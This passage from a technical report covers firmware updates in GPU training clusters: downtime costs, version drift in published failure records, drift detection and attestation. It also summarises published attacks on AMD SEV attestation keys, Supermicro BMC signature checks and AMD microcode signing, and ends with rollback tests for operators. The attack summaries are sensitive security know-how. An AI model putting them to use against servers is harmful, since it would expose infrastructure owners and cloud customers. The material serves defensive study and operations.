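Salpekar and colleagues' replica method reduced the stall for the whole job from 10 minutes to 3. Suppose the fleet has eight replicas of 256 nodes, and the affected replica needs another 10 minutes to recover after the stall. The average loss across the fleet is then 4.25 minutes per interruption, and a 30-day rolling cycle loses 2.0% of fleet time instead of 3.7%.

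The fleet loses less time if each replica is a maintenance domain and no reserve is kept. Every replica is out once for 1.75 hours, and the whole job stalls for 3 minutes each time, or 24 minutes in total. This adds up to 2.15 hours of the fleet's time, or 0.30% of a month, slightly more than the 0.24% for a single outage. The job loses an eighth of its nodes during each update but never stops for long.

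This estimate is optimistic in one respect. Salpekar and colleagues designed their method for failures, and they tested how missing replicas affect model quality on only 256 GPUs, where they found no significant effect on the final model. Eight planned absences a month are few compared with the failures the method must handle, but some steps would still train on less data.

#### A 72-GPU rack as the smallest unit

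A fleet of about the same size needs 228 GB200 racks. If switch updates require a whole rack to be idle, the smallest possible domain is one rack, or 0.44% of the fleet. The ideal domain is more than four times that size, so the constraint hardly matters. With four racks in each domain, the loss from downtime is still 3.7%.

Rolling updates take a larger share of capacity from small fleets. In a fleet of fewer than about 54 racks, or 3,900 GPUs, even one rack is larger than the ideal domain. A fleet of 16 racks would lose 6.8% of its capacity during a 30-day rolling cycle, mostly because one rack is always out. A single outage is therefore even more attractive for a small operator.

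NVIDIA publishes update times for the parts of a rack, but not for a whole rack. In this model, the whole-rack update time affects the cost of rolling updates only if it exceeds the time available for each domain, which is 12.6 hours with four racks.

### Nodes that fail to return

Some nodes won't work after an update. If a fraction $p$ of them fail and each takes $T$ hours to repair, the loss is

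$$C_{\text{fail}} = pNT$$

Neither NVIDIA nor the operators publish a failure rate, so the table uses three assumed rates and a repair time of one week per node. The last column gives the number of spare nodes needed to replace every failed node in 95% of updates, if failures are independent.

| Failure rate | Expected failures | GPU-hours lost | Cost at $2.74 | Spares needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
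| 0.1% | 2 | 2,800 | $7,500 | 5 |
| 1% | 20 | 27,500 | $75,000 | 28 |
| 5% | 102 | 138,000 | $377,000 | 119 |

At a 1% failure rate, the failed nodes cost almost as much as the 1.75-hour outage. Without spares, the loss can be far greater, because a job that needs every node can't restart if any node fails to return, and each hour of waiting costs about $45,000. With 2,048 nodes, the chance of at least one failing to return is 87% even at a 0.1% failure rate.

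The best argument for rolling updates, even in a fleet that can stop all at once, is that failures may not be independent. Suppose a faulty release disables 5% of the nodes that receive it. Updating all 2,048 nodes at once would disable about 102. If the operator starts with a domain of 38 nodes and stops when two fail, the other 2,010 are unaffected. A dedicated fleet can get much of this protection by testing the update on a small group first and then updating the rest in one outage.

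### Costs outside the model

The model assigns the same value to all lost GPU time. A delay just before a deadline may cost much more than the rental price, while an outage between two training runs may cost almost nothing. The model also leaves out technicians' wages, the engineering work behind a rolling update system, and faults caused by running mixed firmware versions. New firmware can also prevent failures, and the time saved could offset part of the cost.

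The largest omission is the security risk of waiting. A single outage can leave the fleet exposed for less time than a rolling update, but only if it happens soon. In a 30-day rolling cycle, nodes wait 15 days on average for a fix. If the operator of a dedicated fleet delays the outage for 60 days until a training run ends, every node waits that long.

For continuous rolling updates, an operator can at least use the model to calculate how much security benefit would justify a faster cycle. Moving from a 90-day to a 30-day cycle costs this fleet about $1.5 million more per quarter and shortens the average wait by 30 days. If a successful attack would cost $100 million, the faster cycle pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of one by at least 1.5 percentage points per quarter. A reduction that large might be plausible for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, but probably not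 for one that requires administrator access to the BMC. An operator could therefore keep a slow cycle for routine releases and switch to a faster one when a serious flaw appears.

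## Version drift and firmware faults in cluster failure records

Published failure records are better evidence about firmware faults than about version drift, because operators report what failed during training runs but almost never the firmware versions on the nodes that failed. A firmware fault doesn't show that versions had drifted, since every node may have the same bad version, and drift can occur without causing any failures.

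### How drift arises

Staged rollouts are probably the most common cause of version drift, since a fleet runs two versions until the rollout finishes. When rollouts for $k$ components overlap, nodes can have up to $2^k$ combinations of old and new firmware, or 32 for five components. An operator who tests only the all-old and all-new combinations leaves the other 30 untested.

Repairs also cause drift, because a replacement part arrives with whatever firmware version the factory or repair depot installed. In *From bare metal to a 70B model*, the AI company Imbue describes setting up 4,088 H100 GPUs in 511 machines and gives a rule of thumb that about 3% of machines break every week in clusters with the newest hardware. At that rate, a fleet of 2,048 nodes would have about 61 breakdowns a week, or about 800 in three months. If one in ten led to a part with different firmware and nobody checked,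 up to 80 nodes would have drifted. The real number would probably be lower, because Imbue found that a few machines broke repeatedly, and many repairs need no new parts.

A node that is offline during a rollout misses the update and comes back with the old version unless something stops it. Updates can also fail or take effect only in part, as with the ConnectX-7 card that keeps running old firmware after a reboot, or a spare slot that never received its background copy. In both cases the new version is on the device, so a careless check could miss the problem.

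Some version differences are permanent, because an operator who buys drives or power shelves from two suppliers needs different firmware for each. A fleet can also drift from the tested recipe because vendors release firmware on different dates, even if every node is the same.

### Planned and unnoticed drift

During a rollout, the operator knows which nodes have the old version and when they should get the new one. NVIDIA's attestation guide for GB200 switch trays allows for this kind of drift. Under the guide, the two NVSwitches in a tray should run the same firmware except for brief periods when an update has reached only one of them.

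Unnoticed drift has no end date and often starts as planned drift, when a rollout reaches 95% of the fleet, the engineers move on to the next release, and nobody updates the remaining nodes. A simple precaution is to give every permitted version difference an expiry date, after which the affected node can't take new jobs.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) argues that even planned drift is dangerous. If nodes can fail and can only exchange ordinary messages, they can't be certain of agreeing on exactly when to switch versions. Nodes with old and new firmware could then follow slightly different communication rules and corrupt the training without a visible error. This argument is theoretical rather than based on recorded failures, and an operator can avoid the problem by stopping the job until all its nodes have switched. Meta's daily training on mixed versions also suggests the risk is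 small for most firmware. But Meta tests old and new versions together first, which an operator can't do for drift it hasn't noticed.

### What the records of training runs show

The best-known record is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100 GPUs, and the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Forty-seven of these interruptions were planned, either for automated maintenance such as firmware upgrades or for operators' changes to the configuration or data. That is slightly less than one a day, although the paper also says that automated maintenance interrupted training at least daily. Some maintenance may have been counted among the unexpected interruptions, 32 of which were for host maintenance. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for keeping jobs running through interruptions, repeats the daily figure as evidence of how much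 maintenance training hardware needs.

The other 419 interruptions were unexpected. Meta sorted them into 18 categories, none of which is firmware. By the paper's counts, 268 of them (64%) involved GPUs. The paper prints 58.7% because its percentage for faulty GPUs doesn't match its count of 148 faulty-GPU interruptions. The category closest to firmware is the GPU System Processor, with 17 interruptions. This small processor inside the GPU runs its own firmware, so the category could include both firmware bugs and chip defects.

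Meta's later record, from a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, attributes some failures to firmware. Salpekar and colleagues report that a fatal bug in the firmware of NVMe drives, the fast solid-state drives inside the servers, caused an increasing number of drive failures. The drives went into read-only mode with critical errors, and automation removed the affected servers. The table of interruptions has no row for firmware, however. The paper discusses the bug under PCIe devices, which account for 122 of the 678 interruptions, and a separate row for SSDs has another 30. If the bug had caused every interruption in both rows, its share would be 22%, but the true share must be lower because the PCIe category also includes GPU errors.

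Salpekar and colleagues don't give the drives' firmware versions, so the bug may have been unrelated to drift. If every drive ran the same version, a little drift might even have left some servers unaffected. The case does show how quickly firmware can change a failure record, since PCIe device problems had been negligible in the previous version of the job.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* is the only one of these records that lists a firmware mismatch as a cause of failure. Reflection pretrained the Beam model on 6,144 GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, and the job recovered 103 times. After a typical restart, the job took about an hour to return to nearly full speed. A later reinforcement learning stage used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and had 99 recorded failures, 89 of which resolved automatically. The report's chart of causes includes "firmware mismatch" under "Miscellaneous", along with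 storage, scheduling delays and dataset problems, but gives no separate count for it. The report also doesn't explain which components were mismatched or how the failure appeared.

*From Detection to Recovery* records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 nodes with 504 B200 GPUs. Five involved the NVLink connections between GPUs, and another five were in a mixed group that included slow performance. The operators relied mainly on XIDs, which are error codes from the GPU driver. Network cards and optical cables don't produce XIDs, so a network card with the wrong firmware wouldn't appear in this data unless it caused some other error. The paper says that failure rates also depend on the driver and firmware version, but doesn't measure the effect.

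Over 73 days and 224 training sessions on that cluster, three nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a node. A faulty part or different firmware could explain this. The paper doesn't report a comparison of firmware versions between those three nodes and the other 60, which would have been an easy way to rule out one of these explanations.

In the largest record, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) count more than 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs in three months. They sort these by symptom, including 19,968 CUDA errors and 5,506 hung jobs. They traced the causes of only a small sample, from jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. They attributed 21 of the 26 hangs in that sample to infrastructure and five to users' code. "Infrastructure" covers both hardware and the software beneath the job, so firmware could account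 for any number of the 21.

| Record | Cluster | Period | Count | Where firmware appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | About 16,000 GPUs | 54 days | 419 unexpected and 47 planned interruptions | As a reason for planned interruptions |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | Not given | 678 unexpected interruptions | In the text, as the cause of some drive failures |
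| *Beam Model Technical Report*, pretraining | 6,144 GPUs | 21.9 days | 103 recoveries | Under "Miscellaneous", without a count |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, reinforcement learning | About 10,500 GPUs | About 4 weeks | 99 failures | Under "Miscellaneous", without a count |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 GPUs | 55 days | 17 failures | In a general remark |
| Wan and colleagues | Many jobs of different sizes | 3 months | More than 55,000 incidents | Nowhere |

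The counts aren't directly comparable, because interruptions, recoveries and incidents are different things. ByteDance's total, for example, includes 9,582 restarts that engineers chose to make.

### A half-updated cluster

Imbue's account comes closest to showing that version drift itself causes problems. Its machines communicated over a fast InfiniBand network of 320 switches, controlled by a central program called the Unified Fabric Manager (UFM). Imbue says large-scale problems on this network usually came from restarting many GPU servers at once or from firmware upgrades, "especially if applied to only half of the cluster". Firmware upgrades could corrupt the UFM's data and force engineers to restart it. Wan and colleagues also list UFM faults as a possible cause of hung jobs, but they don't connect them with firmware.

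This is evidence that a partial update can disrupt a whole network, but not that one node with a different version from the rest can slow down a job. Imbue's account gives only indirect evidence for the second claim. A few of its machines couldn't use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data directly with a GPU, until Dell helped fix them with firmware upgrades. Imbue also says that a single machine with this feature set up incorrectly could limit an entire training run to 30% of its expected speed. Together, these suggest that old firmware on one machine could make a job lose most of its speed. Imbue doesn't report that this happened, or whether the affected machines had different firmware from the rest.

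Other firmware upgrades on small numbers of Imbue's machines fixed processors stuck at 2 GHz and drives that locked up the whole machine. If only some machines had these problems, version drift could plausibly explain them, but so could faults in particular parts that the newer firmware worked around.

### Why drift's share of failures is unknown

When a job stops, operators care more about restarting it than finding the exact cause. ByteDance has made this a principle, and its system removes a whole group of suspect machines if it can't quickly identify the faulty one, because thousands of GPUs would otherwise sit idle during the investigation. This is sensible for the job, but it leaves many records with only a symptom and the action that ended it. If a drive has bad firmware and a technician replaces it, the record will probably describe a drive failure.

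Measuring the effect of drift would require knowing the firmware version on every node at the time of each failure, including the nodes that didn't fail. Suppose 10% of a fleet's nodes have drifted and fail twice as often as the others. They would then account for about 18% of failures instead of 10%. In a record of 17 failures, like the one from the 504-GPU cluster, drifted nodes would have about three failures instead of two, which is indistinguishable from chance. The difference would be obvious in a record of 678 failures, where they would have about 123 instead of 68.

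Large operators could therefore probably estimate what share of failures version drift causes from data they already have. Meta, for instance, records firmware versions for its own network card every five minutes. The analysis would have to account for other differences between nodes, since those with old firmware may also be older or have spent more time in repair. No operator has published such an analysis, so the share could be negligible or substantial.

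### Finding drift

#### Comparing versions

The most direct way to find drift is to compare each node's inventory with the firmware recipe for its hardware. Imbue did this in its health checks, which covered the GPUs' VBIOS, the GPU baseboard, the network cards, the cable transceivers and the PCIe switches. Before relaunching a crashed job, it ran the checks on every available machine and chose the healthiest ones. This is a good time to look for drift because the job has already stopped and a failing node is easy to swap.

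Comparing firmware versions takes little effort and identifies the component that needs attention, but it can miss components that aren't in the inventory. The BMC's list for the DGX H100, for example, omits network cards and drives. A version comparison also doesn't check settings. NVIDIA found one H100 cluster running 12% slower than its reference system, partly because a BIOS setting kept idle processor cores from saving power, which held the busy cores to 3.0 GHz when they could have reached 3.8 GHz. Correcting the setting, which a version comparison would not have revealed, recovered about 4%.

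#### Comparing performance

A performance test can find a slow node whatever the cause. *Guard*, a system that Amazon uses on clusters with thousands of GPUs, collects each node's temperature, clock speed, power use and network errors every 30 to 60 seconds. It compares these readings with those from other nodes in the same job, and flags a node only if several measurements stay abnormal over consecutive periods. If the job has slowed by about 10%, the operator waits for the next checkpoint before acting. If it has slowed by 20% or more, the job restarts at once with a replacement node.

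The suspect node then gets a separate test of one to two hours. Most communication faults show up when the node runs a small job with one other node, so the test doesn't need a large part of the cluster. After Amazon introduced Guard, the variation in step time between runs fell from 20% to 1%, and the average step time fell from 17 seconds to 10.

Guard's detection wrongly flagged 124 of 1,000 healthy samples and missed 78 of 1,000 slow ones. At these rates, in a cluster of 2,048 nodes of which 20 were slow, it would flag about 18 slow nodes and 251 healthy ones, which is a good reason to run the second test before repairing or replacing anything.

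The Guard paper describes heat, unstable power, ageing parts, network faults and processor settings as causes of slow nodes, but not firmware versions. The procedure might not reveal a firmware problem, though, because when a slow node shows no specific error, operators remove it early instead of trying to repair it. A node that was slow only because of an old VBIOS could be removed without anyone noticing the version.

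Comparing nodes with their peers also fails if the whole fleet has the same slow firmware, so operators then need an outside reference. NVIDIA compares its partners' clusters with its own and routinely finds that the partners' clusters are 8% to 12% slower on identical hardware. In the four cases it describes, the main causes were settings in the BIOS, the virtual machine software and NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. One cluster also had a different NCCL version from the reference, and matching the versions closed part of the remaining gap. A performance gap is a reason to check firmware, but it is weak evidence that firmware is responsible.

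#### Attestation

Both of these methods trust what the node reports about itself. Attestation adds a signature. On a GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA describes a check that works roughly like this:

1. The verifier, a program on another machine, sends the tray's BMC a request with a nonce, a random number for this request only.
2. The BMC passes the request to the ERoT of the component in question.
3. The ERoT signs its measurements and the nonce with a private key that never leaves the chip.
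4. The verifier fetches the report and checks that the key's certificate leads back to NVIDIA.
5. It compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA published for that firmware.

The nonce stops an attacker from replaying a report made before the firmware changed. The BMC only carries the report, so a compromised BMC can't alter the measurements without invalidating the signature.

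The verifier can repeat this on every tray in a fleet and list those that don't match. Most measurements are hashes, which either match or don't, so the result is clearer than that of a performance test. But a match proves only that the firmware is the release the reference describes. A verifier that accepts the references for every past release will pass a node that has missed several updates. The operator therefore has to accept both the old and new references during a rollout, and remove the old ones when it ends.

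Reference values also follow the way NVIDIA packages its updates. The BMC and FPGA in a switch tray share one package and one set of reference values, so updating only one can cause a mismatch unless the other's firmware is the same in both releases. The operator can query five ERoTs in the tray, but none of them covers the CPLDs, so those still need an ordinary inventory.

### Two false alarms

Attestation can fail for reasons other than tampering, such as running too soon after a firmware update. The ERoT measures both firmware slots, and NVIDIA's reference values apply only when the two are identical. The slots differ for a few minutes after an update, until the background copy finishes. A verifier that checks each tray as soon as it restarts could therefore report a problem on every tray in the rollout.

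Checking again after the copy finishes should clear the alarm. If it doesn't, the copy may have failed, and the tray has a real problem because its spare slot still contains the old firmware. Delaying the check is therefore better than ignoring mismatches in the spare slot.

The other false alarm comes from a repair to the HBM3 memory on some Hopper GPUs. During the diagnostics that precede a return, NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by burning fuses, which lets the GPU stay in service. The repair also changes the GPU's measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation fails even though nobody has altered the firmware. NVIDIA says this is not a security vulnerability and recommends a newer driver.

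Such repairs may be fairly common, since HBM3 memory was the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, accounting for 155 of 678. If only some nodes have the newer driver, the same repaired GPU could pass in one server and fail in another, so driver drift would look like a problem with the GPU. Because the error message shows only a mismatch, the operator has to look up the GPU's repair history, or update the driver and test again, to tell whether it was repaired or compromised. The title of NVIDIA's advisory mentions drivers only up to r550.90.12, but its list of affected versions also includes 550.113, so an operator who relied on the title could update to 550.113 and still get the alarm.

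## Experiments with old but validly signed firmware

Someone has to try loading old firmware on a device to find out whether it behaves as its manual describes. Researchers have published detailed tests of server processors from AMD and BMCs from Supermicro, both of which supply parts for GPU servers. Each test involved only a few devices, so the results show what an attacker could do to those models, but not how often anyone has done it.

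### Old firmware on AMD's first EPYC processors

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) is meant to let a customer run a virtual machine on a rented server without trusting the server's owner. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and a small security processor on the same chip manages the encryption keys. Before the customer sends any secrets, the security processor uses an attestation key to prove that the chip is a genuine AMD chip with SEV.

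Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, tested old but validly signed firmware on the first EPYC generation, Naples. They used a flaw, already fixed by AMD, in how the security processor's firmware checked signatures. They also needed to replace the server's BIOS image, which contains that firmware. An attacker can do this by attaching a programming device to the flash chip or, on some motherboards, remotely with the ordinary update tools.

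AMD's fix didn't stop anyone with this access, because the security processor accepted every version AMD had signed. An attacker could put the flawed version back on a patched server and run their own code on the security processor. The researchers extracted the attestation keys of three processors and used them to make signatures that were valid under AMD's certificates.

Updating the firmware doesn't help once an attestation key has been extracted, because the key lasts as long as the chip and is the same for every firmware version. A dishonest cloud provider with one extracted key could pass the customer's check on a server with no SEV protection. If a customer's policy allows migration, an administrator could also use a key extracted from any EPYC processor to pose as the destination. Even a fully updated server would then send the virtual machine's memory in a form the administrator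 could decrypt.

AMD confirmed the flaw and told the researchers that it couldn't update the chip's permanent boot code. It could, however, use a BIOS update to change a fuse setting and make the chip trust a different signing key, which would block all the old releases. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. Customers had therefore received the fix as new firmware, but their processors would still accept the old firmware. Revoking the signing key would also not have protected any attestation key that an attacker had already extracted.

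### Attestation keys that depend on the version

Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the attestation key from both the chip's secret and the firmware version. AMD uses this principle in SEV-SNP, a newer form of SEV introduced with the third EPYC generation, Milan.

Each Milan chip has a secret root seed in its fuses. The permanent boot code hashes the seed repeatedly and gives only the result to the first piece of updatable firmware. In simplified form, firmware with SVN $v$ receives

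$$K_v = H^{255-v}(\text{seed})$$

where $H$ is a hash function and 255 is the highest possible SVN. Firmware with SVN 4 can calculate $K_3$ by hashing $K_4$ once more. Firmware with SVN 3 can't calculate $K_4$, because nobody can practically run the hash backwards. Similar chains cover the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, so the final key depends on the SVNs of all three.

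AMD's key server supplies certificates for these keys. According to IETF's *amd key distribution service*, each certificate covers one physical processor combined with one set of AMD firmware. A customer who requires SVN 4 can therefore detect a server running SVN 3, because that server can't produce a signature that matches the certificate for SVN 4.

This is different from refusing to boot, since the old firmware still runs:

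| | Refusing to boot | Version-bound keys |
|---|---|---|
| Old firmware | Doesn't run | Runs, but can't sign as a newer version |
| Who enforces the minimum | The device | Whoever checks the attestation report |
| Who benefits | Everyone who uses the device | Only users who check reports and set a minimum |
| Returning to an older release | Impossible below the minimum | Possible, but customers may reject the server |
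| Main weakness | A way around the boot check | A leaked root seed |

Version-bound keys would suit a fleet operator who wants to be able to undo a bad release. But they don't help a training cluster that never checks attestation reports. Checking only at the start may also be insufficient if the virtual machine later moves to another server. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) suggests changes that would let third parties detect a migration to a vulnerable server.

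The keys also help only if the vendor raises the SVN when it fixes a flaw. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a fix for a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on the security processor. In the Milan update, AMD left the bootloader's SVN unchanged and used a separate bit in the platform information to show the fix was present, so a customer who checks only that SVN can't tell a fixed server from an unfixed one. Unless another SVN rose, each server also keeps its attestation key after the update, so an attacker who reinstalled the unfixed firmware and took control of it could presumably sign a report with the bit set. AMD considers physical attacks outside SEV-SNP's scope and describes the fix as an extra precaution.

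### Extracting the root seed

Anyone who learns the root seed can calculate the key for every version. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) demonstrated this with an attack that disturbed the processor's voltage to take control of the security processor, then extracted seeds that gave valid keys for all combinations of firmware versions. The attack worked on the first three EPYC generations but required physical access.

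Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, got the same result on Milan using only software. They tested EPYC 7413 processors and assumed an attacker who fully controls the server's operating system and can rewrite its BIOS flash. They rewrote the flash through the BMC, so a stolen BMC password could provide part of the access this attack needs.

The researchers started with a flaw in Milan's permanent boot code that AMD had disclosed in 2021 with few details. Milan doesn't block old bootloaders, so an old signed one still loaded and let them run their own code on the security processor. At this stage the version-bound keys worked as intended. AMD had raised the bootloader's SVN in response to the flaw, so the old firmware received only the key material for the lowest SVN. A customer who required a newer version would have rejected the server.

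The researchers then found that the chip blocked firmware from reading the seed's fuses but not from writing to them. Write access let them work out the seed and forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released. The chip had an error-checking feature that could have made this tampering much harder, but it was turned off.

In a May 2026 security brief about the loading flaw, AMD recommended protecting the BIOS flash, for example by rewriting it with an official image. On the fuse problem, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because an attacker has to exploit the loading flaw first. This reply is less convincing because AMD can't remove the loading flaw from existing chips. The flaw is in permanent code, so the chips will keep accepting the old bootloader.

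Newer EPYC generations have an extra check that prevents the loading flaw. Shen and Qin demonstrated the seed extraction only on Milan, so it is unclear whether the newer chips protect their fuses better. Milan owners who don't use SEV-SNP are also exposed, because an attacker could install altered firmware before a server reaches its buyer, and the buyer would have no attestation report to reveal it.

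### Supermicro's incomplete fixes

AMD's chips checked signatures on the parts they were meant to protect, but on some Supermicro boards, an attacker could change which parts of a BMC image the signature check covered. NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), an article for the security company Binarly, showed that the fix was incomplete. The attacks require administrator access to the BMC.

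Each image includes a table of the regions that the signature covers, and the BMC relied on this table before confirming that it was genuine. An attacker could therefore make the BMC check an untouched copy of the original code while installing altered code elsewhere. Supermicro's early fixes limited what the table could contain, but the researchers found other tables that met the new rules.

| Board | Firmware | Result |
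|---|---|---|
| X12STW-F | 01.05.15 | Accepted altered firmware |
| | 01.06.17, first fix | Accepted altered firmware |
| | 01.07.09, second fix | Accepted altered firmware |
| | 01.08.08, third fix | No bypass found |
| X13SEM-F | 01.03.47 | Accepted altered firmware |
| | 01.05.02, first fix | Accepted altered firmware |
| | 01.06.10, second fix | No bypass found without root access to the BMC |

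The second fix for the X12STW-F also removed the checks that the first had added. The third makes the BMC check that the table it uses is part of the signed content. Supermicro confirmed each of the researchers' findings and released the last fixes in January 2026. An operator who installed only the first fix, from January 2025, would still have a vulnerable BMC. GCVE (2025) lists a US government assessment from September 2025 that recorded no exploitation of the first bypass. Binarly has since published sample images for the bypasses, which makes them easier to reproduce.

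#### Downgrades and the location of the check

In 2025, the X13SEM-F also allowed a downgrade from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) tried to install older official images on the X12STW-F after the final fix, and the BMC refused them. His review of the X13SEM-F's code suggests that this board now blocks older images too.

The BMC rejects the old images because they store some regions at positions that the new rules forbid, not because it enforces a minimum version. If Supermicro later finds a flaw in a release with the new layout, the same rules might not stop a downgrade to it. Supermicro still uses the same signing key, so the old images' signatures remain valid.

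Another weakness of the final fix for the X13SEM-F is that its checks run in the BMC's main operating system, where an attacker with root access could potentially bypass them, according to Ivanov. The earlier checks ran in a separate, protected environment. In the earlier tests, the board's root of trust also failed to catch the altered firmware, because at boot it checked only the bootloader and not the operating system kernel that loads next.

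### Forged microcode signatures

Google's researchers found a more basic flaw in AMD's CPUs, called EntrySign, through which an attacker could forge the signature itself. It affects microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out some instructions. AMD distributes microcode updates to fix processor faults.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation of the flaw. A signature normally covers a short hash of a file, so it must be impractical to make a second file with the same hash. AMD's processors calculated the hash with CMAC, a function that isn't secure against someone who knows its key. Every processor needed the same key to check updates, and AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication. Google found that key in an old Zen 1 processor and in later ones up to at least Zen 4. With it, the researchers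 could create new microcode that matched a genuine AMD signature.

The attack requires administrator access to the server. Google tested it on two processors, a Milan server processor and a Ryzen 9 7940HS (Openwall, 2025). In the demonstration, altered microcode made the random-number instruction always return 4. A minimum SVN wouldn't have helped against this attack, just as it wouldn't help against a stolen signing key.

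Google reported the flaw in September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to its customers in December. The new microcode check uses a secure hash function. The security processor installs it before the main processor can load an altered update, which the old check would accept. When a reader of the Openwall mailing list asked in January 2025 whether a downgrade could get around the fix, one of Google's researchers replied that he wasn't sure yet. Binarly (2025) warned the following month that attackers could return systems to a vulnerable state by using a documented way of rolling back microcode.

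AMD again relied on attestation for SEV-SNP customers. It lists the version numbers that show whether a Milan or Genoa server has the fix, so customers can refuse to use a server that doesn't. The two older EPYC generations, Naples and Rome, also received new microcode, but they don't support SEV-SNP, so they can't give customers this proof. AMD added its newest processors, Zen 5, to the list of affected products in April 2025. In June, MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) repeated AMD's statement that it had received no reports of real attacks.

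The fix has been slow to reach machines already in use because it depends on server makers. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a full fix requires a BIOS update from the manufacturer, and that an operating system update can't replace it. Servers without the BIOS update also can't load newer microcode, because they don't recognise its signature format. The last compatible version AMD provides for these servers is from October 2025, so they will miss later microcode fixes until someone updates the BIOS.

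### Recovery and debug paths

A device that checks firmware during normal startup may still be open to attack through its recovery path. On Milan, the permanent boot code loads a recovery bootloader if the main one fails its signature check. Shen and Qin used an old recovery bootloader with a valid AMD signature, which the chip accepted because it doesn't enforce a minimum bootloader version. The boot code had also left the rejected bootloader's contents in memory, where the researchers could use them. A recovery path therefore needs the same minimum version as normal startup, and the device should erase rejected firmware from memory.

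SEV has a debugging interface that lets a server's owner read a virtual machine's memory, but only if the customer's policy allows it. The firmware enforces that policy, so an attacker who can replace the firmware can bypass it. After Buhren and colleagues loaded their altered firmware, it would decrypt the memory even when the policy prohibited debugging.

Test keys are another risk if they remain in finished products. Ivanov reports that the X13SEM-F used them to check parts of its firmware at boot. Supermicro had replied that additional code authenticates the image with production keys, but the bypasses showed that this check could fail too. That is a good reason to remove test keys even when a second check seems to make them harmless.

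A server can also return to old firmware without an attacker. According to Ubuntu, a server with an old BIOS and an old Linux kernel may fall back to the microcode stored in its BIOS when it encounters the new microcode format. That microcode can be much older than the version the server was running. Updated kernels avoid this by using the October 2025 version.

### Applying these results to GPU servers

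None of these experiments tested a data-centre GPU, network card, DPU or ERoT, so they don't show whether an H100 would refuse old firmware. The AMD results also don't apply directly to the DGX H100, because it has Intel processors. For operators, the experiments do suggest that a patched device remains open to rollback if the vendor hasn't raised its minimum version, and that a check in the BMC's operating system is easier to bypass than one in a separate chip or permanent boot code. But the vendor can't repair a mistake in permanent code, as with Milan.

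An operator could test a GPU server with official firmware and a spare node:

| Test | Result if rollback protection works |
|---|---|
| Install an older release with an SVN below the minimum | The device refuses it during the update or at boot |
| Repeat with ForceUpdate on | The device still refuses it |
| Start from a spare slot that contains the older release | The device refuses that slot |
| Use the vendor's recovery method with the older release | The device refuses the image |
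| Install an older release with an SVN at or above the minimum | The device may accept it |

The last test helps interpret the others. If a device accepts a vulnerable release whose SVN meets the minimum, its rollback check may be working, and the operator needs the vendor to raise the SVN. Without the SVNs, the operator can't tell a working check from a broken one. Where NVIDIA's release tables omit them, the operator may have to ask NVIDIA before starting. The tests are worth repeating after major updates, since a new release can remove an earlier check, as Supermicro's second fix did.

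## Case reports of failed updates and recovered devices

Installing firmware, old or new, carries a small risk of bricking the device, which means it won't start again. In most published cases, the update stops with an error or the previous firmware keeps running, and a second attempt works. These cases come from vendors' support notices and users' forum posts, which people write when something goes wrong. They show how updates fail but not how often, because successful updates aren't reported there.

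### How an update can disable a device

Most firmware sits in flash memory, which a device must erase before writing a new image. Sampath (2024), in *Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards*, notes that erasing and writing take orders of magnitude longer than reading. If the power fails during that time, the slot holds a partial image, which fails its signature check at the next boot. A device with a second slot can use the other copy, unless that copy is also damaged or someone has raised the minimum SVN above that copy's SVN.

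A heavy workload can also disrupt a firmware write. NVIDIA says its update software measures how busy a DGX H100 is and warns the administrator if the load exceeds a set threshold. The company doesn't give the threshold or say which components a heavy load can disable.

Sending the wrong image is a common mistake but usually harmless, because the package header identifies the devices the package is for. In an example from NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* page for the DGX B300, an administrator sends the motherboard package to the GPU tray. The update stops with a message that the package doesn't contain the requested component, and the administrator tries again with the right file.

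The last step, activation, can also go wrong, and misleading progress reports make this more likely. On GB200 systems, a full log file can cause a successful update to show a "Critical" status, according to NVIDIA. On the GB300, a finished VBIOS update can still show 0%, and one model of power shelf is out of contact for about ten minutes while its controller updates and restarts, according to NVIDIA's list of known issues. An operator who mistakes this silence for a failure and cuts the power could interrupt a working update and brick the device.

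### Recovery, from the cheapest method to the dearest

| Method | Works remotely? | Signature check | Anti-rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the other slot | Yes, automatically | Still applies | Still applies, so the spare must meet the minimum |
| Re-flash through the BMC or HMC | Yes | Still applies | Still applies |
| Recovery image | Yes, if the BMC supports it | Part of the OCP design | Depends on the device |
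| Network card's flash recovery mode | Forcing it requires a visit | Depends on the card's permanent code | Depends on the card's permanent code |
| DPU's RShim interface | Yes, through the DPU's own BMC | Still applies if Secure Boot is on | Not documented |
| External programmer | No | Only at boot, if the device has a boot check | Only at boot, if the device has a boot check |
| Board replacement | No | Applies on the new board | Applies, with the new board's own minimum |

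#### The other slot and the BMC

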